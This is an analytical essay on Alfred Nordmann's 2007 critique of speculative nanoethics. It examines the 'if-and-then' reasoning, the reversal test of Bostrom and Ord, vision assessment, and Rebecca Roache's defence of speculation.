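# Alfred Nordmann's "If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics" (2007)

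## Nanoethics in 2007 and the reasoning Nordmann criticised

Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) is about how people argue over technologies that do not yet exist. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, published it in the first volume of *NanoEthics*, a journal on the ethics of technologies that work at the scale of billionths of a metre. He objected that much of this ethics starts from a mere possibility ("if this can be done") and ends with a demand on the present ("then we must"), although nobody has shown that the possibility is likely. Most of his examples came from nanotechnology and human enhancement, but he thought debates about biology and the brain often used the same reasoning.

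In the 2000s, the word "nanotechnology" covered two different things, which Adam Keiper distinguished in *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, spring 2007). Nearly all the research dealt with new particles and materials, some of them already on sale in cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and food containers. The other nanotechnology, machines that would build objects atom by atom, existed only in theory and computer models. Eric Drexler had first described the idea in detail in the 1980s. Enthusiasts imagined factories the size of a microwave oven that could make laptops, and tiny devices that would repair cells and hold off ageing. The US government was spending about $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology, but none of it went to these machines.

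Even so, official promises were large. An essay in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) predicted that nanotechnology would change how almost everything is designed and made, from vaccines to car tires. The National Cancer Institute gave nanotechnology a key role in its plan to end suffering and death from cancer by 2015. Roco and Bainbridge's *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a report sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, proposed combining nanotechnology with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, which it said could bring a "tremendous improvement" in human abilities.

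In *Mind the gap* (2003), Mnyusiwalla, Daar and Singer, working in Toronto, called for more work on the ethics of nanotechnology. They reviewed the literature, funding and policy documents, found very little serious research on ethical, legal and social issues, and warned that this neglect could derail the technology. Congress required by law that some nanotechnology funding go to research on societal concerns, among which it listed the enhancement of human intelligence and AI that exceeds human capacity. Scholars responded, and in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Rip counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports within six years of the Toronto paper. Some in the field were unsure that it had a subject of its own. John Weckert, the journal's editor, conceded in his first editorial that the issues might not be new in any interesting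 sense.

Nordmann suspected that promoters of the technology had their own reasons to welcome ethicists. In *Knots and Strands* (2007), he put the principle as "if it has social impact, it must be real". A philosopher who worries in print about molecular factories makes them sound as if they are on the way. Nordmann was himself a party to this dispute, having coordinated a European Union report that answered the American one. He summed up the difference by saying that the Americans thought people need new technology to realise human potential, while the Europeans thought they need social innovation to realise the potential of technology.

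Nordmann came to ethics from outside, called himself "a reluctant ethicist", and admitted that his critique drew little on ethical theory. The physicist Richard Jones met him at a working group on the ethics of human enhancement. In the Soft Machines post *Against nanoethics*, Jones reported that Nordmann opened by saying he was not really in favour of studying the subject, partly because ethical concern is a scarce resource.

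### The if-and-then

Nordmann calls this pattern the "if-and-then". Such a statement begins with a technology that someone might develop and ends with a consequence that supposedly needs attention now. The future appears merely possible, even improbable, in the first half and inevitable in the second. In his words, "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

Nordmann's clearest example, about ageing, begins with a conditional that he accepts as "true and perfectly legitimate": if we were ever able to conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the means amounts to murder. Even someone who thinks conquering ageing is impossible can accept this, because the conditional is not a prediction.

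The next step is to answer the question that the conditional only raised. Nordmann quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research against ageing, who saw no difference between preventing a death by ordinary medicine and by defeating ageing. Even if he is right, his claim covers only the case where the treatment exists and somebody withholds it.

The argument then moves from withholding a treatment to withholding support from research that might one day lead to one. A doctor who withholds a working drug lets a patient die whom the drug would have saved, but a citizen who declines to fund a research programme lets someone die only if the programme would have succeeded in time with that support and did not without it. That condition is uncertain, but the argument proceeds as if it were settled. By the end, a person who merely doubts that biomedical research can bring immortality "within some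 relevant period of time" has become complicit in murder. Doubt about the facts now counts as a moral offence, so anyone who gives the most natural reply to the argument, that the research probably will not work, is incriminated by it.

De Grey's quoted words go only as far as the second step. The final accusation is Nordmann's reconstruction of where such talk leads, and he quotes nobody making it in that form. The reconstruction is a convincing account of how a conditional claim can lose its "if", but it is weaker evidence that people in the debate argued this way.

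Nordmann compares the if-and-then with a conditional about global warming that he considered healthy: "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades." The grammar is the same, but he says people who heard this asked whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, rather than designing an ethics for life under water. The if-and-then skips such questions about present conditions, which alone decide whether the "if" will come true.

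Other examples in the paper include arguments that we must protect mental privacy because brain-machine interfaces would read minds, that we must reorganise the economy for abundance because molecular manufacturing will arrive within 20 to 50 years, and that criminal law must hold machines responsible because they act more and more on their own. Nordmann noticed that some people treated the same idea more carefully than others. When the philosophers James Moor and John Weckert raised the tapping of brain activity in 2004, they hedged it heavily. A German conference of lawyers and data protection experts took up a similar thought in November 2006 with, by his account, far fewer qualifications.

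How does the "if" get lost? Nordmann describes several "sleights of hand", and they are not equally easy to convict.

### Foreshortening

Foreshortening a conditional means going from "if X happens, then Y" to "Y is coming" without asking whether anything in the present makes X likely. Nordmann took two examples from writers he regarded as sensible. One was a *Guardian* article by Madeleine Bunting from January 2006, whose headline said the race to re-engineer humans had no stop button. It predicted that in 30 years people would live to 110 and routinely use memory enhancements and brain implants. The article called this "anything but" far-fetched because it was the most conservative of several scenarios that had set off a fierce debate. Nordmann objects that no cognitive scientist or medical researcher had vouched for the forecast, so its credibility rested on the fact that people were making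 it. His logic is right, because the most conservative of several scenarios can still be far-fetched if they all are.

The other example came from James Wilsdon of Demos, a London think tank. Nordmann's reference list dates Wilsdon's *Financial Times* essay to 2007, but Pielke's blog post *Transhumanism* (2006) had excerpted it in February 2006, when Demos published its collection on human enhancement. Wilsdon began a sentence with the words "as the technologies for human enhancement start moving" and described their path from science fiction into the laboratory and eventually the marketplace before making his main point. The word "as" presents this path as background, so a reader who disputes Wilsdon's main point has already accepted the background without challenge. José López had made a related observation about nanotechnology in *Bridging the Gaps* (2004), where he argued that storytelling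 devices from science fiction carry readers across the gap between what is technically possible today and inflated promises for the future.

Nordmann saw the same thing in the structure of the Demos book itself, Miller and Wilsdon's *Better humans?* (2006). The editors raised the problem of hype in their introduction, but their practical suggestions took ever more radical enhancement for granted. He thought they should first have suggested finding out what new capabilities people would actually face.

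People who expect rapid change often cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and extend it to technology in general. Nordmann found this reasoning in the unpublished draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain-computer interfaces. Implanted electrodes, training and software were allowing totally immobilised patients to spell out words on a screen by concentrating. According to the minutes, the speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 (five letters a minute, by Nordmann's conversion), and at "a similar rate of progress" communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020.

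Neither the minutes nor Nordmann's paper contains the calculation behind that date, so this report supplies one. At 150 words a minute, with six characters to a word (counting the space) and 8 bits to a character, as in Nordmann's own conversion, speech runs at 7,200 bits a minute. A rise from 2 to 40 bits a minute in four years is a factor of 20, or about 2.1 a year. If the speed keeps multiplying at that pace, it passes speech in about 2013 and reaches 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020, about two hundred times the assumed rate of speech. But the same two measurements also fit a straight line that climbs 9.5 bits a minute each year. On that line, patients reach about 173 bits a minute in 2020, or roughly 22 letters, and catch up with speech around 2760.

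So "a similar rate of progress" is ambiguous, and the forecast depends on an unstated choice of curve, which two data points cannot settle. Neither curve gives a date of 2020. A doubling every two years from 2006 comes close, yielding 5,120 bits a minute in 2020. This may be a coincidence, since a different estimate of the bits in speech would shift the date, but it fits Nordmann's suspicion that Moore's Law was the unspoken standard.

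The workshop's minutes used conditional wording such as "assuming" and "might", and Nordmann concedes that the workshop did not claim the extrapolation would hold. He objects that it did not question the extrapolation either. He adds that in this case there was no trend to extrapolate, because steering a device by concentration does not lead to the communication of thought. He reasons that a thought has meaning, and that on some theories meaning exists between people and not inside one brain. This is a serious objection to mind-reading, but it has much less force against the forecast in the minutes, which concerned speed, because a patient could spell at the pace of speech without a machine that interprets thoughts.

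### Conflation

Another way to drop the "if" is to argue that the future in question has already happened. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan did this in his essay for the Demos collection. He wrote that agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport systems "are all attempts by us to transcend our nature", and that nobody thinks they make us less human. spiked's *Can technology make us more or less human?* (2006) quotes the reasoning behind this list, that humans are a species in flux and there is nothing wrong with trying to be stronger, faster or smarter. The philosopher John Harris argued similarly. A review of his book *Enhancing Evolution* in The New Atlantis (2008) describes his delight in pointing out that books and glasses, let alone pacemakers, already enhance us. If all this is true, an opponent of human enhancement also has to explain what is wrong with existing technologies such as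 plumbing.

Nordmann called Caplan's remark "plainly wrong". He argued that farmers and plumbers made the world more manageable for people whose strength and intelligence stayed as limited as before, and did not set out to overcome human nature. He accepted that these technologies changed people's values and identities, but not towards transcendence, since every gain in power brought new dependencies and new kinds of ignorance. He also thought Caplan had conflated two projects with opposite aims. Education and public works cultivate human ingenuity, while the visions of enhancement and molecular abundance would free individuals from having to use it.

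This reply relies on a distinction between enhancement effects and human enhancement, which is central to much of the paper. An *enhancement effect* is a gain in performance for a person whose limits stay the same. Glasses improve eyesight only while they are worn, and Viagra works for a while on a body with limited stamina. *Human enhancement* in Nordmann's strict sense would remove or reduce the limits themselves, for example through unlimited life extension, new senses, or direct links between minds and machines. Enhancement effects already exist and deserve ethical scrutiny without any if-and-then reasoning. He held that human enhancement needs scientific breakthroughs that looked "theoretically possible at best", and that all known technology produces only enhancement effects.

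Nordmann expected counter-examples to that last claim and tried to answer them in a footnote, which lists vaccination, pacemakers, deep-brain stimulation and brain-machine interfaces among the technologies that produce mere effects. Vaccination is a poor fit for that list. Nobody can take off a vaccine. It changes the body and not the world around it, the change can last for decades, and it reduces a physical limit, the body's weakness against a disease. Nordmann answers that such technologies have not changed the human life-span or aimed at removing limits. The point about life-span holds if he means the maximum. Bostrom and Ord, in *The Reversal Test* (2006), cite a US bioethics council's remark that American life expectancy had risen by thirty years in a century while the maximum had hardly changed. The point about aims is harder to accept, since smallpox vaccination was meant to remove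 people's susceptibility to smallpox.

Part of the trouble is that "limits" can mean one person's or the whole species'. In an online *Appendix A* on the definition of enhancement, the historian Michael Bess distinguishes between boosting a trait someone already has, adding a capability that only other people have, and adding a trait that no human has ever had. An implant that gave a tone-deaf person perfect pitch would remove that person's limit without changing humanity's. If Nordmann means the limits of the species, vaccines and present-day brain implants do not exceed them, because natural immunity and ordinary speech are well within the human range. However, his wording often suggests that he means the limits of the individual.

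Elsewhere Nordmann says that the distinction concerns attitudes towards technology, not how much people change. People with the humbler attitude see vulnerability as a basic condition and look for tools that help them live with it, while the others regard it as an unfortunate accident to be put right. On this account, a vaccine need not count as enhancement. But the same brain implant could count as an effect in a hospital and as enhancement in the hands of a company with grander plans, so the distinction cannot be used to classify devices or to judge which of them are feasible.

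Nordmann's case against Caplan doesn't depend on a sharp line between plumbing and the abolition of death. Even if one shades smoothly into the other on some scale of "improvement", the existence of plumbing is no evidence that anyone will abolish death. The feasibility of each new step is a separate question, and Caplan's list is no help in answering it.

### Straw men and the burden of proof

Nordmann thought Caplan and Harris also made their opponents look foolish by portraying sceptics as people who deny that human beings have ever changed. He found a subtler version of this tactic in the paper by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (his text misprints Ord's first name as "Tony"), whose argument is much stronger.

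Bostrom and Ord ask readers to suppose that a medically safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence exists, and to consider whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. Nobody can calculate this, so people rely on intuition, which may suffer from *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. Their evidence includes a survey of Californian electricity customers. One group had reliable service at higher rates, the other had poor service at lower rates, and researchers offered both the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 percent of each group chose what they already had, and fewer than 6 percent chose what the other group had.

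The *reversal test* is meant to detect this bias. When someone believes that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, we ask them whether lowering it would also be bad. If they say yes, they are committed to the view that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, a point from which a small move either way makes things worse. Most points on a curve are not local optima, so it would be surprising if we happened to be at one. The person therefore owes an explanation, and if they don't give one, we have reason to suspect bias.

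An explanation is often available. Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds: evolution may already have tuned the trait, the disruption of making the change may outweigh its benefits, the risks may outweigh the gains, or we may owe nothing to people who would exist only because of the change. They grant that disruption alone could be reason enough not to make everyone four inches taller, given the size of our clothes and buildings. They also set aside moral objections that do not depend on consequences. For intelligence, though, they find all four explanations inadequate.

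Nordmann objects that this sets up a false dichotomy, in which one must either believe that human nature cannot be improved or endorse cognitive enhancement. He adds that it reverses the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming must provide evidence that the threat is real, but here those who "refuse to prepare" for an unknowable future must first show that they are not biased. He compares this to creationists treating the absence of absolute proof for evolution as a point in their favour.

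Most of this criticism fails. The test allows a person to oppose a change without thinking the present state ideal, as the example of height shows. Nordmann acknowledges in a note that Bostrom and Ord look for other arguments and claim to find none that works. In that case, the narrow choice results from their argument about intelligence, not from a trick in the set-up. The burden falls on those who have already asserted that more intelligence and less would both be harmful, not on people who simply decline to prepare. The comparison with creationism also fails, because the test relies on the rarity of local optima, not on anyone's lack of proof. The comparison better fits an essay by Bostrom on human-level AI, which Nordmann discusses next.

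Nordmann admits that his criticism "does not apply straightforwardly" to a second test, the *double reversal test*. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the loss. Surely people should take it. Years later the poison begins to vanish, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless something prevents it. Should they poison the water again to stay as they are? If that seems absurd, then the higher level of intelligence is apparently acceptable, and it is hard to say why people should not have raised their intelligence to that level directly. The test does not assume that the present level is or isn't optimal, so criticising belief in optimal levels does not refute it. Nordmann instead rejects the whole approach, saying that a human being is not a collection of parameters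 that someone can optimise one at a time. That may be right, but it needs an argument of its own, which pointing out a dropped "if" does not provide.

Philosophers who accept the general approach have also criticised the first test. Clarke, in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), argues that those who devised the test overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof and that it is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

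Nordmann could have made a simpler point. Bostrom and Ord begin by explicitly supposing that the enhancement is safe and affordable. By the end of their introduction, they claim that most people underrate the case for "developing and using" genetic means of raising intelligence. There may be a case for using them if they turn out as supposed. But anyone deciding today whether to develop them doesn't yet have a safe and affordable version, and should also weigh the chance of getting one and the harm done along the way, both of which the opening supposition leaves out.

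## Nordmann's objections and the ethics he proposed instead

Showing that people drop the "if" doesn't prove that debating remote technologies is a mistake, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Nordmann therefore needed more general objections, and he offered three: that speculative ethics rests on credulity, that it wastes a limited supply of ethical concern, and that some of its questions are unintelligible.

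### Credulity

Nordmann argues that we should not take supposedly tough-minded foresight seriously if it depends on credulity and "intellectual sleight of hand". His argument assumes that the forecasts behind speculative ethics persuade people by tricks such as foreshortening, and that a forecast without evidence should carry no weight in a decision.

One source of credulity is confusing what is physically possible with what is technically possible. Something is *physically possible* if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and *technically possible* if humans can build it. Nordmann thought many promises about nanotechnology relied on the unexamined assumption that engineers can make whatever physics allows. Drexler's molecular factories are an example. A computer model may indicate that a certain arrangement of atoms would be stable, but it doesn't show how anyone would put the atoms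 there.

Physical possibility doesn't establish technical feasibility, so a critic can fairly say that a machine permitted by physics has not been shown to be feasible. This doesn't show that the machine is infeasible, because what humans can build changes with time, and in the disputed cases nobody knows what they will be able to build in thirty years.

Nordmann's criticism of Nick Bostrom has the same weakness. In his essay for the Demos collection, Bostrom wrote that assuming artificial intelligence to be impossible or thousands of years away was "at least as unwarranted" as assuming the opposite. He argued that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption", so it was important to consider that intelligent machines might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann calls this an inference from lack of certainty to equal probability, but Bostrom does not assign equal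 odds. He says that neither confident answer has much support, and a reader who agrees has to allow for both. Nordmann is right that the quoted lines contain no evidence for 50 years in particular, but they also give no reason to plan as if the machines will not come.

So the charge of credulity, if correct, shows that a forecast lacks authority, but not that the future it describes is unlikely. Nordmann's next objection requires that future to be unlikely.

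### Scarce concern

Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource that people must not squander on incredible futures, "especially when they distract from on-going developments". Ethicists, journalists and advisory committees do have limited time, but his argument holds only if the time spent on remote technologies would otherwise go to pressing matters and would do more good there.

Nordmann's claim about distraction is empirical, but the 2007 paper supports it only with examples. He says that the prospect of mind–machine interfaces overshadows the computing that engineers are already building into everyday surroundings, and that molecular manufacturing overshadows new materials. He doesn't show that anyone neglected one subject because of the other. Researchers have since run experiments on a version of the claim about AI.

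Nordmann gives a better example in the later *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, where he argues that fracking "crept up, stealthily" on policy makers and technology assessors because they expected the future energy mix to come from the latest science. They therefore missed an existing technique that was in plain view. This explanation is plausible, but he gives no evidence that their interest in the future caused the oversight. Forecasters who had considered a wider range of futures might also have noticed fracking.

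Whether time would do more good elsewhere depends on how large a possible harm is as well as how likely it is, as Nordmann's critics soon pointed out. Even if he is right about everything else, the scarcity of attention could justify giving much less of it to remote technologies, but cannot by itself justify giving them none.

### Are the questions intelligible?

Nordmann's most ambitious claim is that it is "strictly speaking impossible to imagine ourselves as something other than we are". He only sketches his two arguments for it. The shorter one is that we bring our present selves into every picture of a different self. Even people who wish they had no bodies want something better for themselves.

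In the longer argument, Nordmann begins by asking what it would mean to enhance a human being as a whole, a more or less integrated bundle of body, mind, history and purposes. He sees no vantage point for judging whether humanity would be better if more people were like Mahatma Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and he wonders whether a crowd of Gandhis and Kings would start beating each other up. He admits that improving oneself is easier to picture, as when a mediocre pianist wishes to play like Glenn Gould, but he thinks this is because we already know how people improve, through education, immersion and ambition. Anyone who wants a technical substitute for these has to adopt an engineer's view and treat the person as a set of separate functions. Each function is then described with a comparative, such as smarter or stronger. Nordmann says the familiar debate about enhancement can begin only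 after this step.

The argument does not prove unintelligibility. The joke about the crowd works because we understand the proposal. We know roughly what it would mean for more people to resemble Gandhi, but not how they would get on with each other, so the question is meaningful even though the result is uncertain. The pianist example supports Nordmann even less. If someone can intelligibly wish to play like Gould through practice, the wish still makes sense when the person hopes for an implant instead. The implant may be impossible or not worth having, but neither would make the wish unintelligible. People also often assess a single function without forgetting the rest of the person. An optician measures only eyesight, and the patient then decides whether glasses are worth wearing.

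In a note, Nordmann concedes an important point to transhumanists, who want technology to carry humanity beyond its present limits. He grants that they need not claim to imagine their future selves. They may welcome a transformation because it would surprise them, much as people fall in love or enter therapy without knowing who they will be afterwards.

A more modest objection still holds: improving one function does not necessarily make a person's life better. Nordmann describes Galileo, Shakespeare and Einstein as people who flourished because their surroundings let their abilities develop. He also notes how stereotyped the proposed upgrades are: living longer, jumping further, sleeping less. Anyone who argues that a better memory would make people better off should describe the world in which they would use it. That is a fair demand, but it concerns the benefits of enhancement and would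 apply equally to a device already on sale.

### Two ways of asking about the future

Nordmann traced much of the trouble to how people pose the question, drawing on the philosopher Günther Anders. In the 1960s, Anders argued that technology had once developed within history, as societies pursued their own open-ended purposes, but that nuclear weapons had reversed this relation. Once humanity could destroy itself at any moment, all later history had to unfold under a condition that technology had set.

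Nordmann saw a similar reversal in talk about nanotechnology. People who ask "what will the future bring?" treat technological change as given and wonder what will become of them. He wanted them to ask instead, "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" On that view, a new technology is somebody's proposal, which people can turn down.

Nordmann argued that we have no sound standard for evaluating what the future will bring. In his view, neither a fixed human nature nor the status quo will do. Humans have changed through history, and an opponent can always dismiss a fixed human essence as unwarranted metaphysics. As for the status quo, anyone who asks about a transformed future has already granted that it will not last. He also rejected, as paternalism, the claim that we know what is good for the people of the future. Someone who wants to avoid paternalism at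 all costs could adopt laissez-faire and accept whatever results from people's more or less considered choices, but would then no longer be making ethical judgements.

His companion papers explain why paternalism troubled him so much. In *Design Choices in the Nanoworld*, Nordmann argues that cyborgs, if they had selves at all, would be no more alienated from themselves than we are, so we have no right to call them deficient on their behalf. Yet he also thinks we must act on our own values, because we have no others. In *No Future for Nanotechnology?* (2008), he borrows the philosopher Hans Blumenberg's observation that societies tend to pass directly from "not yet", when a technology is only a promise and it seems too early for criticism, to "no longer", when they already live with it and criticism comes too late. Nordmann objects on political grounds that citizens who think this way never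 reach a moment when they could intervene.

Nordmann leaves open whether his four standpoints exhaust the options. They don't, because we can also ask what future people will probably want by their own standards. If we object to leaving them poisoned water, we are hardly imposing a preference peculiar to our own time. Paternalism is a real worry when we ask whether our descendants should be cyborgs, but much less of one when we ask whether they will be alive and healthy.

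Nordmann's preferred question also faces this difficulty, because a society that refuses a technology today makes a decision for its descendants based on its own values. The question's real advantage is practical, since citizens can put it to a particular agency or company, which has to defend a promise it is making now.

### Judging promises in the present

Nordmann saw two respectable strategies for ethicists of emerging technology. They can study issues already present in the research, such as honesty about promises and fairness in distributing funds. Or they can wait for a definite problem, as happened when the toxicity of nanoparticles led to a new discussion of how to govern risk.

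Nordmann's own proposal starts with vision assessment, an idea he took from Armin Grunwald, a German researcher in technology assessment. The assessor asks whether a promised technology is credible, whether it would solve a problem that people acknowledge, what criticism of the present the promise implies, and why the promise requires us to change. According to Nordmann, Grunwald thought that different statements about the future need different treatment. If someone makes a confident prediction, the assessor should check how far-fetched it is. If someone describes a future in order to bring it about or prevent it, the description may need ethical or political judgement. If a future is only an uncertain possibility, the public should help shape the research.

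The National Cancer Institute's goal for 2015 shows how this could work. An assessor could ask what evidence supported the date, and also how the promise was affecting people in the meantime. In March 2006, Sidney Wolfe of the Public Citizen's Health Research Group criticised such promises as insensitive to the hopes and fears of cancer patients, an objection that didn't depend on a forecast of his own.

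Some writers doubt that vision assessment differs much from the methods it was supposed to improve on. Karafyllis (2009), in *Facts or fiction?*, placed it close to scenario techniques. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, argues that Nordmann defines anticipation too narrowly, as preparation based on knowledge of what may come, and that vision assessment and thought experiments are themselves forms of anticipation. This disagreement is partly about what "anticipation" means. But assessors still have to speculate, though conditionally, because they can't judge whether a promise is credible without working out what would have to happen for it to come true.

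Nordmann also drafted *Converging Technologies* (2004), a report in which a European Commission group of 25 experts recommended engineering *for* the mind and body instead of engineering *of* them. Engineering of the mind would alter the brain, for example with implants. Engineering for the mind supplies tools and surroundings that help people as they are, as a lever helps a weak person lift a heavy load.

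The 2004 report makes the case partly through a short science-fiction story. In the story, brain implants go on sale and demand is high. Five percent of the implants never work, and another 5 percent of users lose access within three months. Half of the remaining users have to close their eyes or otherwise stop to concentrate, and a few suffer brain damage or go mad. The product fails because a voice-operated wristband has offered the same services for years. The experts were speculating too, but they said so, and they used the story to question the assumption that everyone would want an implant once it worked.

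Nordmann later argued for this preference on grounds of efficiency. In his nanoworld paper, he calls engineering of body and mind an "inefficient and unoriginal" use of technology because it serves one customer at a time, whereas new infrastructure can improve decisions and cooperation across a society. This is doubtful as a general rule, since medicine has achieved a great deal by treating one patient at a time, and infrastructure that reaches everyone can also harm everyone. The 2004 report concedes that both approaches make the mind a target of design, and that under either one people may surrender freedom and responsibility to machines. The distinction may help a funding agency set priorities, but it can't be used to judge which technologies are safe.

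Nordmann argued that ethicists in 2007 should be looking at deep-brain stimulation, smart environments and new materials. In deep-brain stimulation, an implanted device acts on the brain instead of reading signals from it. It was already helping patients with tremors or severe depression to resume a nearly normal life "on the flick of a switch". Nordmann found its influence over movement and mood disturbing, and thought it suggested remote-controlled humans more than liberated ones. He compared the procedure to very small lobotomies, which is a poor comparison because the stimulation can be switched off. Smart environments use radio tags and networked computers to guide and constrain what people do. He included new materials because, he argued, hardly any technical development of the twentieth century had mattered more than the introduction of materials like plastics.

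Nordmann's objections still leave room for imagining improbable scenarios. Philosophers have long used them, as when Descartes supposed that a demon might be deceiving his senses. Nordmann says philosophers take such scenarios seriously enough to learn from them but not seriously enough to believe them. He recommends one that begins "Suppose you were free to choose your body and mind" and asks whether you would choose to be more or less as you are. He thinks such a question can reveal what we want from technology and can prompt research, for example on how long people feel better after cosmetic surgery.

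In his paper on anticipation, Nordmann recommends imagining whole alternative societies, which readers can judge as tourists judge a foreign country. He objects only when someone calls the imagined society a possible future, because that encourages people to prepare for it. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that we cannot imagine ourselves as other than we are. If people can make sense of choosing a different body and mind in a thought experiment, they can also make sense of it in a forecast, so Nordmann can only object that nobody has shown the forecast to be likely.

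### Rising seas and mind-reading machines

Nordmann accepted concern about the future, and his model for it was the response to global warming. As he tells it, people checked whether the trend was real without having to assume breakthroughs in basic science or entirely new capabilities. Once satisfied that it was, they looked for political measures and specific technical programmes that might slow it, though he doubted that they were doing enough. His remark that nobody was working on an ethics for life under water is an overstatement, since coastal planners do prepare for higher seas, but it is sensible to establish the evidence before responding.

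Nordmann later tried to turn the contrast into a principle by distinguishing two senses of "future". In what he calls the trivial sense, the future is a later moment in the world as we know it. Projections of sea levels, however grave, are about the future in this sense because they extend a trend that people can already measure. In the non-trivial sense, the future is a different era created by new capabilities, in which people's values have changed along with their tools. Privacy rules for mind-reading machines are meant for a future of this second kind. To work out what such machines would do to privacy, we would need to know how society will develop before they arrive. Nordmann holds that this knowledge is unavailable in principle, and he therefore calls the task incoherent.

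Nordmann's own examples don't clearly separate "the world as we know it" from what lies outside it. He says people can train for surprises in the known world because versions of them have happened before. Pilots, for example, simulate engine failure in a thunderstorm, and firefighters practise for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant. But his list also includes someone cloning "a sheep or a human being". Scientists had cloned a sheep, but nobody is known to have cloned a human. Presumably he thought the two similar enough, which is reasonable. But that means precedents come in degrees, and whether a technology belongs to the known world depends on an estimate of how far it is from anything people have done.

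### Telling reasonable extrapolations from the rest

At the end of the 2007 paper, Nordmann worries that he has thrown out reasonable extrapolations along with the wild ones. He answers that we can recognise the reasonable ones "without looking at the extrapolated scenarios", for example by seeing that they underwrite currently funded research. On life extension, he says a critic need only question the ideas behind current work, without deciding whether tiny robots that repair cells are a likelier route to long life than better public health. If biologists treat cells as factories with repairable machinery, they are already challenging how people understand themselves, whether or not anyone ever builds the robots.

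This is a good reason to examine funded research, but a bad way to identify reasonable extrapolations. The cancer institute's goal for 2015 had money and official authority behind it, but people were still dying of cancer after that date. Under Nordmann's criterion, anyone with enough money could make any extrapolation count as reasonable by funding a laboratory to work on it. The criterion would also accept some of the forecasts he criticises. A few pages earlier, he had criticised the forecast that paralysed patients might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020, but it grew out of active research on brain–computer interfaces, so it passes his test.

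Funding also follows policy. The 2004 expert group urged the European Commission to make "converging technologies" a research priority. Years later, according to a Science Europe workshop report, Nordmann said that the concept had "in some sense disappeared" as a label in Europe. If budgets measured likelihood, the underlying technologies would have become less likely when the label went out of fashion. Judging by funding can also mean overlooking technologies. Someone who watched only visionary research programmes would have missed fracking, by Nordmann's own account of how experts overlooked it.

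Funding does show that a vision matters now. Grunwald points out that we can intervene only in the present, and that we use ideas about the future to decide how. An imagined future can therefore redirect money and effort even if it never comes true. That is enough for some of Nordmann's purposes, because a critic can ask whether a funded vision is desirable without asking whether it is likely. But his objections about credulity and scarcity concern *incredible* futures, so applying them requires a judgment about likelihood.

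He had better tools for that job than the funding test. In a note to the same passage, he says an extrapolation is reasonable when it appears in a physical model as the natural consequence of conditions humans have already created, as with global warming. In his later paper, he recommends consulting the history of technology. For example, he suggests judging promises about delivering drugs to precise targets in the body by looking at the record of "rational drug design", and also checking how well past forecasting exercises performed. Both methods supply evidence about what is likely to happen. But he thinks historians will report that things never turn out as planned, and that doubt applies equally to forecasts that a technology will not arrive.

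## Defences of speculation and the positions in between

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in *NanoEthics* in 2008 and called the issue of speculation a red herring. She thought ethicists should join scientists and others in maximising whatever is most valuable, and need not concentrate on current problems or those most likely to arise. She argued that refusing to consider scenarios that seem too speculative would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of our most important ethical projects.

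Roache aimed this reply at Nordmann's claim that ethical concern is scarce. She set aside his complaints that speculation makes remote scenarios look likelier than they are and that it raises unintelligible questions. She wrote in a note that neither makes a compelling case against speculation by itself and that the second problem "arguably does not exist at all", but said she had no space to explain why. Nordmann's argument about unintelligibility is weak, so she loses little by setting it aside. Ignoring the other complaint is riskier, because her own proposal needs people to judge likelihoods reasonably well.

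### Small chances of large losses

Roache criticised Weckert and Moor, who wanted to apply the precautionary principle to nanotechnology. That principle lets people act against a serious danger before they have proof of it, and its supporters usually prefer it to cost-benefit analysis because it is more cautious. But Weckert and Moor restricted it to "credible" threats. Roache objected that they would therefore ignore some dangers that even a cost-benefit analyst would count, because cost-benefit analysis supports preparing for an unlikely outcome if it is bad enough.

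Suppose, to use an example that is not hers, that one problem will certainly kill 10 people, while another has a 1 percent chance of arising but would kill 10,000. The expected loss from the second is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 lives, ten times the loss from the first. An ethicist who took up only likely problems would choose the first.

A larger expected loss doesn't by itself tell the ethicist where to work. Suppose a year of study would save half of the 10 lives at stake in the certain problem, but would reduce the remote problem's expected loss by only 1 percent because nobody knows what the remote technology will look like. The year would then save five lives if spent on the certain problem and one if spent on the remote one. The comparison of expected losses is also very sensitive to the estimate that the remote problem has a 1 percent chance of occurring. If the chance is one in a thousand,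 the two expected losses are equal, and if it is one in ten thousand, the remote one is a tenth as large.

Roache also argued from cases, which King, Whitaker and Jones examined one by one in *Speculative Ethics* (2011). She pointed out that we send rescuers after a child trapped in a cave even when they will probably fail. King and colleagues imagined children lost in several caves, with too few rescuers to search them all, and concluded that the rescuers should start where they are most likely to succeed. That is right if each cave holds one child. But if rescuers have a 5 percent chance of saving fifty children in one cave and a 90 percent chance of saving one child in another, searching the first saves 2.5 children on average and searching the second saves 0.9. Roache was arguing about unequal stakes, which their version of the case leaves out.

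Another of Roache's cases was the possibility that bacteria will become resistant to every antibiotic, which she thought people would neglect if they looked only at current problems. King and colleagues replied that resistance was already a problem. They cited a review of 31 articles, which found that patients with a resistant *Staphylococcus* infection were more likely to die than similar patients with a treatable one. But they conceded that preparing for a total loss of antibiotics would be right even if the work brought no benefit now, which is most of what Roache wanted to show.

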